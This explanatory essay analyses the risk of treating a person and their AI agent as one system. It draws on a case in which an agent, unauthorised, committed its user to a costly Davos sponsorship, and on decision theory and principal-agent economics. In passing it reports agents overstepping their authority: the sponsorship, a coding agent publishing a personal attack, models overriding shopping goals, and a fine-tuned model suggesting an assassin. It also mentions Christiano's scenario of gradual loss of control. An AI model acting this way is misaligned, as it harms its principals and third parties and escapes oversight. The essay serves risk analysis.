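# Analysing the risk of a person and their AI agent as one system

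## What it means to treat a person and their AI agent as one unit

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through tools such as email, code or payments. People now use agents for errands, office work and programming. When the work goes wrong, the harm can come from the person who gave the instruction, from the agent, or from the way the two combine. In combined risk analysis, the analyst treats the person and the agent as one system and assesses what harm they could cause together, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The idea is older than language models, but there seems to be no settled procedure for applying it to them.

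In March 2026, The New York Times reported a case from that January, in an article that also ran as The Star's *AI agents* (2026). Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny technology company in San Francisco, wanted to give a speech at the World Economic Forum, the yearly gathering of business leaders and policymakers in Davos, Switzerland. Before going to bed, he asked an agent to arrange it. While he slept, the agent searched the internet for people connected with the event, sent them text messages and tried to negotiate a speaking slot, or at least a coffee with someone he wanted to meet. It secured the slot through a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, but it also committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about US$31,000), against his original instructions. He could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000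 just to attend.

### Three descriptions of one event

One can say that Heyneman did this, using a tool. He picked the software, let it message strangers in his name and went to sleep. On this view, one would assess him as a careless user, like someone who leaves a machine running overnight.

One can also attribute the act to the agent. Heyneman had asked for a speaking slot, and the agent promised money he had not agreed to spend. On this view, the risk assessment covers the software, and Heyneman is the first person it harmed.

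Or one can say that Heyneman and the agent together produced an outcome that neither chose. Heyneman never wanted a sponsorship, and the agent was dealing with Davos only because he had given it a task there. The commitment that led to the bill depended on both of them, because it went through only when the agent was able to accept terms and nobody was awake to refuse them.

These descriptions match fairly well a classification from tort law, the law of compensation for harm. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) distinguishes pure tool use, where the person controls each step, from joint planning, where the person typically sets the goal and the agent works out the steps, and from autonomous drift, where the agent shifts its own subgoals or takes unvetted actions without checking back. Read literally, the definition of drift would cover the Davos agent, which did not check back. Yao nonetheless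 classifies the case as joint planning, provided the interaction log shows that the sponsorship was a means to Heyneman's goal. Under this rule, an action counts as drift only if no chain of steps connects the agent's aim to the user's. Yao classifies the harmful step rather than the whole incident, because an incident can start as joint planning and turn into drift halfway through. The law uses separate tests to decide who should pay.

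The published facts do not quite settle which description is right. Andrew Lee, whose company built Tasklet, the platform Heyneman used, says in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that such problems can arise when a prompt gives the agent conflicting instructions. If that happened here, Heyneman's own wording was part of the cause. But Lee has an obvious interest in that explanation, and neither news account includes the prompt.

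For someone trying to prevent a repeat, the choice of remedy favours the joint description. If Heyneman was careless with a tool, the remedy is to warn users, and if the agent misbehaved, it is a better model. Lee instead advised in the Times article that the agent be allowed to draft any number of emails but not to send any without checking first. This changes the arrangement between the man and the model rather than either one, so an analysis of only one of them would leave it out.

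### The terms, and a definition of risk

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI agent acts, here Heyneman. Delegation makes someone a principal. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe delegation as humans giving one or more AI systems responsibility for a task they want done. The pair is a principal and the AI agent they have delegated to, considered together. A departure is an action by the agent that its principal did not authorise, such as the sponsorship.

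The unit of analysis is the thing whose behaviour and risk the analyst is describing. It could be the model, the agent, the person or the pair. Choosing the pair only settles what the analysis describes, and does not imply that the agent is a colleague or has intentions of its own. Critch and Krueger locate agency primarily in humans so that their arguments do not depend on AI systems having a perspective. Yao similarly holds that current systems cannot form a shared intention with anyone, although they behave enough like a planning partner that users relax their oversight.

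"Risk" needs a definition that works for any of these units. The usual one in engineering comes from Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, two American analysts of nuclear safety, who proposed in 1981 that a statement of risk answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? How bad would it be? Each answer to the first question is a scenario *s*, with a probability *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

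R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

Kaplan and Garrick argued against reporting risk only as probability multiplied by consequence. A frequent nuisance and a rare, ruinous event can have the same product, but the people exposed to them would not regard them as the same. Kaplan and Garrick also answered the objection that no list of scenarios is ever complete by adding an entry for everything the analyst has not thought of. For most users of personal agents, an overnight sponsorship deal would probably have belonged in that entry before January 2026.

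The unit of analysis decides which scenarios get onto the list at all. For the Davos case the lists might begin like this:

| Unit of analysis | A scenario on its list | Where a probability could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model writes an acceptance of a price that its instructions rule out | Repeated runs on invented negotiations |
| Agent | The acceptance goes out to a real counterparty | Runs with the tools and permissions switched on |
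| Person | The founder grants access to messaging and reviews nothing until morning | Observation of how people set up and supervise agents |
| Pair | The acceptance goes out and nobody stops it before the other side relies on it | Observation of the two together, or a calculation from the parts that allows for their effect on each other |

The risk from an agent can depend heavily on how its principal supervises it. Suppose the agent attempts an unauthorised commitment in one negotiation out of 100, and a principal who reads every outgoing message stops nine out of ten of those attempts. Together they make one unauthorised commitment per 1,000 negotiations. If the principal is asleep and the agent needs no approval, the rate is one per 100. The model and its test scores are the same in both cases.

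The consequence column also depends on whose losses the analyst counts. Heyneman lost nearly €4,000 and suffered some embarrassment, while the organisers held a promise of 24,000 francs from someone who could not keep it. The analyst has to state whose losses count before answering the third question.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea of treating a person and a machine as one system is decades older than today's AI. In 1983 Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who studied how people work with complex technology, argued that design and analysis should start from the single "joint cognitive system" that operator and machine form, rather than treat them as two separate systems that interact. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) recounts that in 1985 Woods defined a cognitive system as one that is goal-directed and uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan,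 monitor and modify its actions. A person and a machine can meet that definition together even when the machine alone would not.

Two features of this tradition apply well to a person and their AI agent. Hollnagel and Woods cared mainly about whether the joint system stays in control of what it is doing, and less about what it produces. By that standard, the Davos pair failed overnight, even though it got the slot. Their definition is also recursive. A driver and a car form a joint system, which is part of a larger one that includes the traffic, so the analyst must say where the boundary lies. The same applies to a founder, an agent, the platform the agent runs on and the company that operates the platform.

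The tradition is less helpful for producing the kind of numbers Kaplan and Garrick wanted. The 2024 review describes a perspective that focuses on how well the team performs as a whole rather than on its individual members, human or automated. It also lists methods researchers have developed for evaluating joint systems, such as Joint Activity Testing. Knowing how well a team performs as conditions change is valuable, but it does not by itself give the probability of a particular loss.

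Critch and Krueger were concerned with human extinction, but their vocabulary also suits a sponsorship bill. They classify delegation by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, with the humans first. Single/single delegation runs from one human stakeholder to one AI system, single/multi from one stakeholder to several systems, multi/single from several stakeholders to one system, and multi/multi from several stakeholders to several systems. The pair, as defined above, is the single/single case. A "single human stakeholder" may be an institution, if it is organised and agreed enough internally that the AI system can treat it as one person. They say it is an open research question when that condition holds. Two departments of the same company, for example, may give conflicting instructions.

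They also name three human capabilities that delegation depends on. Comprehension is the ability to understand how the system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain hold of the situation when the other two fail. In Davos, Heyneman instructed his agent once, at bedtime. He had little understanding of how it would negotiate, and no control over it until he woke up.

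Critch and Krueger then warn against stopping at the single/single case of one person and one system. Once one person can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders want some control over it, its creators may disagree about how to use it, the creators have reason to sell copies, and rival groups have reason to build their own. Soon there are many principals and many systems, and their interactions can cause trouble that no pair would cause alone. Their example is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to trading algorithms that competing parties were running at the same time. An accurate risk figure for one pair is therefore a starting point, but multiplying it by the number of pairs in the world could be badly misleading.

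The most recent version is also the most explicit about what the unit contains. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, propose that the relevant unit for any reported result is a configured system:

S = (M, H, E, U)

M is the model. H is the harness, the software around the model: its prompts, memory, tools, credentials, retry rules and approval screens. E is the environment in which the system acts, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. In ordinary speech, "the agent" means M and H together. Separating them matters because H can change while M stays fixed. Lee's approval step for outgoing email, for example, is a change to H. Zhu and Cai cite SWE-agent, a coding agent whose designers argued that the commands and feedback available to a model materially shape its behaviour.

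Zhu and Cai describe such a system along three dimensions: how much authority it holds, how long its goals and permissions persist, and how directly its actions affect the world. The Davos agent could make a commitment without approval, kept working through the night, and dealt with real people who could hold Heyneman to what it said. These dimensions don't measure the model's intelligence, so a weak model with broad credentials would get the same description.

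Zhu and Cai distinguish two groups of people from U, the principal. A human operator may approve or monitor actions on the principal's behalf without being the principal. People whom the system affects, such as the businessman in Switzerland, may not have delegated or operated anything. Zhu and Cai place these affected people outside the system and say they need separate channels for notice, complaint and remedy. This usefully corrects any analysis that measures safety by the pair's satisfaction, since a result that satisfies the pair can still harm someone else.

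The formula is a definition and computes nothing. It specifies what an analyst must hold fixed, and write down, before a figure means anything.

### What a test of the model alone leaves out

Developers mostly test AI systems by themselves, against a human baseline. In *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should evaluate human–AI teams as well. Much of their case concerns jobs and the direction of research, but one argument bears directly on risk. Laboratories run dangerous-capability tests to find out, for instance, whether a model could help someone design a biological weapon. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these are in essence tests of a human–AI team, focused on bad outcomes. A model that can explain a dangerous procedure does no damage until someone wants the explanation and can use it. Evaluators therefore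 need to know how much the model would help that person, which they cannot measure by testing the model alone.

The argument works well for misuse. It works less well for the risk from an agent acting with nobody directing it, because there is no person to include in the test. Kulveit and colleagues also say that looking at the AI alone would "greatly underestimate the risks", but they give no figures. It is not obvious whether testing the model alone generally underestimates or overestimates risk. It may well underestimate the risk when the user is malicious, but it may overestimate it when the user is careful and honest, since that user catches some of the model's mistakes.

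Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that making an AI system more accurate on its own can make the team less useful, because people struggle to predict when a highly complex model will be wrong. If that is right, no fixed correction can turn a model's score into a score for the person and AI together, since one can rise while the other falls.

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, a study of AI agents in the workplace. They start from an earlier framework by Weidinger and colleagues, which holds that evaluating the technology alone cannot establish that a system is safe, because a capability indicates only a possible hazard, and whether harm follows depends on the people using the system and the setting. They generated 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 job tasks and added 233 cases that had already occurred. Erroneous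 actions by agents made up 30.6% of the combined collection, and the erosion of workers' skills and oversight made up 21.3%. They conclude that most workplace agent risks arise from how agents and people work together.

Those percentages are not a reliable measure of risk. A language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the scenarios, and its prompt told it to consider human interaction as one of three layers of risk, which partly explains why so much risk appeared there. The 45 workers who rated a sample for plausibility gave it 4.03 out of 5 on average, which suggests that the scenarios are sensible but doesn't show how often any of them happens. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, La Malfa and colleagues have supplied a long and useful list of what can go wrong, but no estimate of how likely it is.

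Nobody in this debate proposes to stop testing models on their own. Kulveit and colleagues suggest three tiers of testing, with standalone benchmarks for cheap screening, simulated users for quick iteration, and real participants for systems close to deployment. The last tier is slow and expensive because someone has to recruit people and obtain ethical approval. Simulated users avoid those steps, but Kulveit and colleagues concede that they probably under-represent fatigue and cognitive bias. This gap matters for risk analysis, which needs to count cases such as a tired person approving a message at midnight without checking it properly.

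### The lack of a standard method

These are reasons to analyse the pair, but there seems to be no standard method for calculating the combined risk of a principal and an AI agent. *AURA* (2025), which aims to remedy a lack of unified tools for evaluating agent risk, assesses one action at a time, scoring it in context along several dimensions. It treats people as overseers who refine the assessment and can override the agent, so it does not assess their own errors. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) includes the person in its model. Risks emerge from the interaction of task, AI and human factors, and one failure can set off another, as when unclear responsibility leads people to stop taking any. But the model is conceptual and does not produce a probability.

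An analyst who wants a figure therefore has to combine steps from several fields. Reliability engineers have long calculated how often a system fails when one part is supposed to catch another's errors. Experiments on delegation measure how people change once they have an agent to rely on. Models of AI misuse estimate how much assistance adds to what a person who already intends harm can do, and the incidents of 2026 show what agents do beyond their instructions. The law of agency has rules for dividing a loss between someone who gives an order and someone who carries it out. None of this work was designed for a case like Heyneman and his agent, and some of its assumptions will not hold there. The first assumption to check is that the principal and the agent are connected closely enough, and have similar enough aims, for a single description of the two to be true.

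## Deciding whether the pair can be analysed as one system

An analyst can always draw a boundary around a person and their agent and record what crosses it. For example, a bank could log every instruction its staff give their agents and every payment that follows, then count the bad payments without asking who decided what. This black-box approach requires no assumptions about goals or cooperation, and it gives a reliable failure rate as long as nothing changes.

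Predicting what happens when something does change is harder. In the earlier invented example, a principal reads every message and so cuts the agent's unauthorised commitments from one per 100 negotiations to one per 1,000. A second pair could have the same final rate only because its agent rarely attempts such commitments, while its principal reads nothing. If both principals go on holiday and leave their agents running, the first pair's rate rises tenfold and the second pair's stays the same. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the two pairs' logs, because the rate was the same in both.

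Predicting the pair's behaviour under new conditions requires a model of how its members interact. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) extends the older idea of a joint cognitive system to AI by treating both members as cognitive agents. In one of its examples, the single human pilot of a large airliner and an onboard agent change how they divide tasks during the flight. This representation includes both members in one system but doesn't specify how they decide what to do. The simplest model would replace them with one decision-maker, and a mathematical result addresses when this is legitimate.

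### A shared goal and a single decision-maker

The strongest formal case for a single unit comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone is trying to achieve by watching what they do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned it into a game for two cooperating players, a human (or principal) and a robot (or agent):

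M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of possible states of the world. Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot, and T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. Θ is the set of preferences the human might have. R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward both players receive in state *s* if the human's preferences are θ. P₀ is a probability distribution over the starting state and the preferences, and both players know it. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

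The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see what the other did. The reward is always the human's, so a robot that learns its owner wants coffee in the morning should fetch the coffee rather than want coffee for itself.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which a person and a robot cook together. The person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes) and cannot tell the robot which. At each step, each prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they complete the right recipe and 0 otherwise.

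Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a technique from earlier work on decentralised control to show that finding the best joint behaviour for two decision-makers reduces to a problem with one. In the kitchen example, the argument runs as follows.

1. Describe each player's behaviour as a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for everything the player may have seen so far. Because the players share a reward, each pair of policies has a single score, and they have no conflict over which pair is best.
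2. Imagine a coordinator who sees what both players can see, namely the state of the kitchen and all past actions, but who does not know the recipe.
3. At each step the coordinator assigns the robot an action, such as adding bread. The human's best action depends on the recipe, so the coordinator gives the human a decision rule instead: add bread if you want a sandwich, and tomatoes if you want soup.
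4. The human applies the rule and acts. The coordinator sees the action and updates the probability of each recipe. If the human adds tomatoes, the recipe must be soup. If the rule had been to add meat in either case, the action would have revealed nothing.
5. The coordinator is now a single decision-maker choosing under uncertainty about a hidden state, which consists of the kitchen and the recipe together. Computer scientists call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and have standard methods for solving it.

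The theorem is that for any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward. So at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's current belief about θ. The number of hidden states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible preferences. The reduction is this simple because θ is the only private information in the game and never changes. If each player kept making private observations, the coordinator would have to track those too.

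Solving the single problem can still take a lot of computation. With four choices per player and two recipes, the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 combinations to consider at each step. With ten recipes, it has more than four million. Because the human knows everything relevant, Malik and colleagues avoid most of this work by calculating the human's best reply to the robot's plan instead of searching through every possible rule.

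The game also gives a reason not to measure the two members separately and add up the results. In another example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person first makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, so a person with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that expects people to act this way would interpret two staples as a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. An analyst who had only observed this person working alone would predict the wrong first move.

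### What the single-unit result assumes

The players have a common goal because the game has only one reward function. The person must also know what they want and keep wanting it. Both players must see the state of the world and each other's actions, which was not true in the Davos case because the principal was asleep.

The strongest assumption is that the two can coordinate in advance, because the best joint policy is the best they could do if they agreed on everything before the person learned θ. In the kitchen, the robot can read tomatoes as a signal only if it knows which rule the person is following. Most people using an agent for the first time have no prior agreement with it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both players to follow a set coordination policy is "clearly infeasible in reality", although they think the result could help in training people to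 be better teachers.

The original result also assumes that the person always picks the best action. Malik and colleagues relax this. They need only the probability that the person picks each action, provided that this depends on how valuable the actions are given the robot's plan. One common version is

P(a) ∝ exp(β · Q(a))

where Q(a) is the value the person can expect from action *a*, and β measures how reliably they choose well. If one option is worth 1 and the other 0, a person with β = 1 picks the better one about 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 about 95% of the time.

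This makes the model far more usable for analysing risk, but the formula only covers mistakes that people make less often when the consequences are worse. It doesn't fit someone who approves messages at midnight without reading them, because they will let through a serious mistake as readily as a minor one. For that person, the analyst would need a separate probability of not looking at all.

So the theorem gives good support for the claim that an analyst loses nothing by modelling two members as one decision-maker if they share a goal, see the same events and have a settled way of working together. A programmer who has used the same coding assistant for a year and reads every change may come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but it would be a mistake to assume that every pair does.

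### When interests or information differ

Economists usually start from the opposite assumption, that the person who delegates (the principal) and the one who does the work (the agent) want different things. Michael Jensen and William Meckling set out the standard account in 1976, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to AI agents. Whenever the two parties' interests or information differ, delegation has three costs. Monitoring is what the principal spends on checking. Bonding is what the agent's side spends on assurances and limits. Residual loss is the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made.

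Employers often reduce the gap with incentive pay, such as commissions or shares. Incentive pay does not work on an AI agent, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* relies on the other two remedies: people review the agent's actions, and developers build limits into it. When a principal lets an agent do more without asking, monitoring costs less and residual loss rises. Suppose, again with invented figures, that approving every message costs a principal 50 francs of time a week and leaves an expected loss of 5 francs. If the agent asks only about messages that involve money, review costs 10 francs and the expected loss is 25. With no review, the expected loss is 200. The middle arrangement is the cheapest, at 35 francs a week, although its expected loss is five times that of full review. These totals exclude any losses to the people who receive the messages.

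It is less obvious why an AI agent's decisions should differ from its principal's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in 2016 that the agents economists study are people with desires of their own, whereas misalignment in AI arises entirely from missing information, because designers who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. Hadfield and Koh are less confident in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025). They compare a reward specification to an incomplete contract, which cannot cover every situation, and conclude that although AI agents are optimisers, nobody can be sure what they are optimising. They cite an experiment in which a language model trained to write insecure code also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. Nobody had asked for that, and a better description of the user's wishes might not have prevented it.

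Hadfield and Koh also note that most people dislike work but AI agents need not, so designers may be able to prevent shirking without any monitoring. This is probably a real difference from human employees, but preventing shirking would not stop an agent from doing too much, which is how the sponsorship in Davos came about.

AI agents can be hard to monitor even if software records everything they do. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) gives two reasons. An agent may hold task-relevant information in internal representations that nobody can read off its parameters. Monitoring also takes effort even when it is possible, and if it didn't, there would be little reason to delegate. The second reason seems more convincing for everyday use. A full log of an eight-hour run is of little help to a principal who delegated the task because they had only ten minutes.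 Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, adds that monitoring typically takes more effort as tasks become more complex, especially when the principal could not do the task themselves, and as agents receive more discretion.

### The dispute over agency rents

In this theory, an agent can profit from being hard to monitor. A repairer who would do a job for 1,000 francs may get 1,200, because the customer cannot tell how difficult the job is. Economists call the extra 200 an agency rent. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes these rents from agency failure, in which the principal gets less of what they want, whether or not the agent gains anything.

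Hanson was responding to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, influence-seeking systems spread, and people gradually lose control. Hanson read this as a claim that agency problems will become catastrophic as agents become more capable, and he argued that the large economic literature on these problems doesn't support that claim. Economists have found that agency problems are worse when more of the agent's information and actions are hidden, when outcomes are noisier, when the agent is harder to replace and when agents can coordinate with one another. They have not found that smarter agents make the problems worse, other things being equal. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the resulting losses are modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch looking for advisers, and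 doubts that the child would be worse off for choosing smarter ones.

The argument has some force against the view that intelligence alone makes delegation go wrong. But the losses are modest in large part because most of these models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, just not which one it took, and so can design a contract around the worst options. People who delegate to AI agents often don't know what the agent could do, so it can surprise them in ways these models leave out. The models also rarely include a principal who reasons less well than the agent, which is the case that worries Christiano. Hanson would answer that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is special. That is fair, but the existing models still aren't evidence about situations they exclude.

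There is some direct evidence of conflict between principals and AI agents. According to a comment under Hanson's post, Phelps and Ranson found in a 2023 experiment that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' objectives in a simple online shopping task. Both models are long out of date, and one small task cannot show how common such conflicts are.

Rent seems to be the wrong quantity for analysing a single pair. The Davos agent gained nothing from the sponsorship it agreed to, so the rent was zero, yet its principal still lost money. Residual loss includes that loss but not the organisers' loss. Hanson's list of what makes agency harder is more useful here than the size of the rents, because an analyst can check each item for a particular agent.

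### The same goal with a different attitude to risk

Two parties can agree on what they want and on the probabilities, and still choose differently. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who are each planning dinner. Both much prefer a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations to a mediocre one that does. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the first and are certain of getting one at the second. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, and Kate books the mediocre one.

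The standard way to evaluate such a choice is expected utility, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If the fashionable restaurant is worth 10, the mediocre one 4 and no dinner 0 (invented values), the expected utility of the risky option is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is more than the certain 4. But Kate cares more about avoiding the bad outcome. If she gives it a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the risky option is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to her, and she prefers the reservation. An agent that maximises expected utility on Kate's behalf would send her to queue outside the fashionable restaurant, even though it had her tastes and beliefs exactly right.

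Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin flip with a gain of 10 or a loss of 1 to one with a gain of 1,000,010 or a loss of 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, so an agent that considers only expected value would be indifferent between them, but most of the people it might act for would not be. Clatterbuck and colleagues say that robust evidence from surveys, experiments and real economic behaviour shows that most people are at least somewhat averse to risk in most situations.

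This matters for the choice of unit because the cooperative game scores policies by their expected reward, so it has no separate place for Kate's caution. One can try to build the caution into her values, for instance by saying that she values reliability, but Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to keep it separate. Keeping it separate also lets a risk analyst give the person and the agent different attitudes to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways of designing an agent. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk, while an off-the-shelf tool has one that the developer has fixed or tightly limited. A single risk attitude may be enough to describe a user and their proxy agent, but with an off-the-shelf tool the analyst should expect a mismatch for any user who differs much from the default.

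### How the right unit can change during a task

Yao's three types of interaction, used above to describe the Davos case, suggest that an analyst's choice of whether to treat a pair as one system can change within a single task. Yao contrasts a request to draft an email with a request to book the cheapest flight to a conference. For the email, the user types a prompt, the model produces text, and the user decides whether to send it. For the flight, the agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and complete the purchase without further input.

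The email is close to pure tool use, so the analyst can treat the person as the one who acts and the software as a component with an error rate. The flight is joint planning, so the analyst needs to model both the person and the agent. Yao divides joint planning by who sets the direction. In the first arrangement, the person chooses the goal and the agent works out the steps, and the main danger is that the agent will take a step the person did not want. In the second, the agent recommends a course of action and the person carries it out, as when a lawyer files a brief containing cases that a chatbot invented. The main danger there is that the person will trust the agent more than it deserves. In autonomous drift, it would be wrong to model the pair as one decision-maker.

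These labels apply to stages, so a single incident can have several. Yao's example is a coding agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. Delegating the coding work was joint planning. Writing the attack moved towards drift. Publishing it without review raised another joint planning question, which was whether the agent should have asked before taking a step with legal consequences.

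Yao classifies a step by using the interaction log to answer four questions. Had a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the step? Was the step within the agent's stated scope and permissions? Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or affecting third parties? An analyst can use the same questions to decide where one stage of a task ends and the next begins, because the person's influence usually changes at those points.

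The categories serve a legal purpose, though, which limits their use in analysing risk. An unauthorised step that Yao counts as joint planning, such as the Davos sponsorship, is still a departure in a risk calculation.

### A test for choosing the model

Together, these sources suggest five conditions to check, though they don't provide a checklist. If all five hold, it is reasonable to model the pair as one decision-maker. If any fails, the analyst can keep the same boundary around the pair but changes the model inside it.

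| What to check | The single-decision-maker model holds if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The person and the agent would rank the likely outcomes in the same order, including the risky ones | Give the agent its own objective, or only its own attitude to risk if that is the sole difference |
| Authority | The agent is able to do only what its principal has authorised | Add departures as separate events with their own probability |
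| Information | Each can see what the other has seen and done | Model what each one knows separately, and count a review only against errors the reviewer could have seen |
| Time to intervene | The person can notice an action and stop it before it takes effect | Stop counting the person as a safeguard for that action |
| Stability | The same task leads to similar behaviour when repeated | Report a range instead of one rate, and measure again after every change |

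A shared instruction is weak evidence that the person and the agent have the same goals. An agent can follow the words of a request and still rank the outcomes differently from the person who wrote it, so the analyst should compare their choices in a few awkward cases, such as a better result with a downside the person never mentioned. Authority is easier to check, because permissions are usually written down. The analyst should compare what the agent can do with what the person has agreed to. The instructions alone aren't enough for this, because an agent told not to spend money can still spend it if it has access to a credit card.

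The person may not see what the agent did, and the agent may act on material that the person never saw. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that reads a vendor's web page and may then act on claims that the person would have rejected. If the person then approves the purchase, they may have checked the price, but they have not checked those claims.

There is time to intervene if the person can notice an action, decide to stop it and do so before it becomes irreversible. Critch and Krueger quote a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete. A slow action can also be impossible to stop in time. If an agent spends six hours on a negotiation while its principal sleeps for eight, the principal cannot intervene.

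Stability differs from the other checks because a failure also makes the black-box record less useful for prediction. If behaviour shifts from one week to the next, last month's log is a poor guide to this month, whatever model the analyst uses. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) report in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that agents built on language models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of a prompt and can lose track of a task over longer contexts. They distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. Running a task once gives an analyst a poor measure of both.

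Suppose an assistant drafts emails that a person reads and sends. The assistant has a narrow goal and no authority to send anything, and the person can take as long as they like over each draft. The drafts may vary with the wording of the request, but they all go through the same review. The main weakness is that the person can see the whole draft but may not know where a figure in it came from, so the review catches a rude sentence much more reliably than a wrong number. For most purposes, the pair can still be modelled as one decision-maker with a fallible component, as long as the person really does read the drafts. If they press send without looking, they still have time to intervene but aren't using it, and the analyst should model how the person actually behaves rather than the review the software allows.

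An agent that runs overnight with access to messaging and payments fails more of the checks. The person and the agent may agree on the broad goal, but the person probably hasn't said how much money or embarrassment they would accept to reach it. The agent can do things that nobody has authorised. It learns things overnight that the person won't hear about until morning, if at all, and nobody can stop it before then. Its behaviour also depends on whoever answers its messages, so a trial run with one counterparty may be a poor guide to how it will behave with the next.

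In the evening, the person chooses the goal, the wording and the permissions, and the person and agent can reasonably count as planning together, so modelling the whole episode as an agent acting alone would oversimplify it. From bedtime on, the analyst has to model the agent as a separate actor, limited by the permissions set that evening. In the morning the person returns with fewer options, because some of the commitments the agent made overnight may already bind them.

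A small change to the agent's permissions can also change which model the analyst needs. If the agent may write messages overnight but must hold them until its principal wakes up, they are still drafts in the morning, and the analyst can use the email assistant model for outgoing messages. If the agent may also spend up to 100 francs without asking, those purchases still need the overnight model. It therefore makes sense to apply the test to each kind of action the agent can take, rather than once to the agent as a whole.

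## Calculating how often the pair fails

A joint failure is a harmful outcome that neither member of the pair prevents. To calculate how often this happens, the analyst takes one kind of action at a time and asks who could have caught the problem. Most delegated work has one of two structures.

In a parallel search, the person and the agent both look for the same problems, and a problem gets through when both miss it. For example, a chemist and an AI assistant might each check a planned experiment for hazards. The rate of joint failure is

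P(joint failure) = P(agent misses) × P(person misses | agent missed)

where the vertical bar means "given that". In act-and-review work, the agent proposes an action and the person approves or rejects it:

P(harm) = P(harmful proposal) × P(approval | harmful proposal)

For the invented negotiating agent from earlier, with a principal who reads every message, the second formula gives 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

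Both formulas follow from the definition of conditional probability, so they are true of every pair. The only difficulty is estimating the last factor. The person's ordinary error rate, measured without the agent, can be used only if the person is as good at catching the agent's errors as any others, and checks as carefully with the agent as without it. If the person can't see the action, or can't stop it in time, the last factor is 1 and the pair's error rate equals the agent's.

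### Radpour's argument for judging the pair

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) uses the parallel structure to argue that safety benchmarks apply the wrong standard. The paper criticises LabSafety Bench, which Zhou and colleagues used to test how well AI models recognise hazards in scientific laboratories. According to Radpour, Zhou and colleagues concluded that current models are unsafe to deploy because none got more than 70% of the hazard identification questions right.

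Radpour replies that laboratories already depend on people who get tired, overlook things outside their focus and grow used to shortcuts. An assistant that catches two hazards out of three can still help them. In one row of Radpour's table, a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI finds 70%. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so the pair finds 94%, 14 percentage points more than the person alone. For a tired person on a night shift who finds only half the hazards, the same AI cuts the misses from 50% to 15%.

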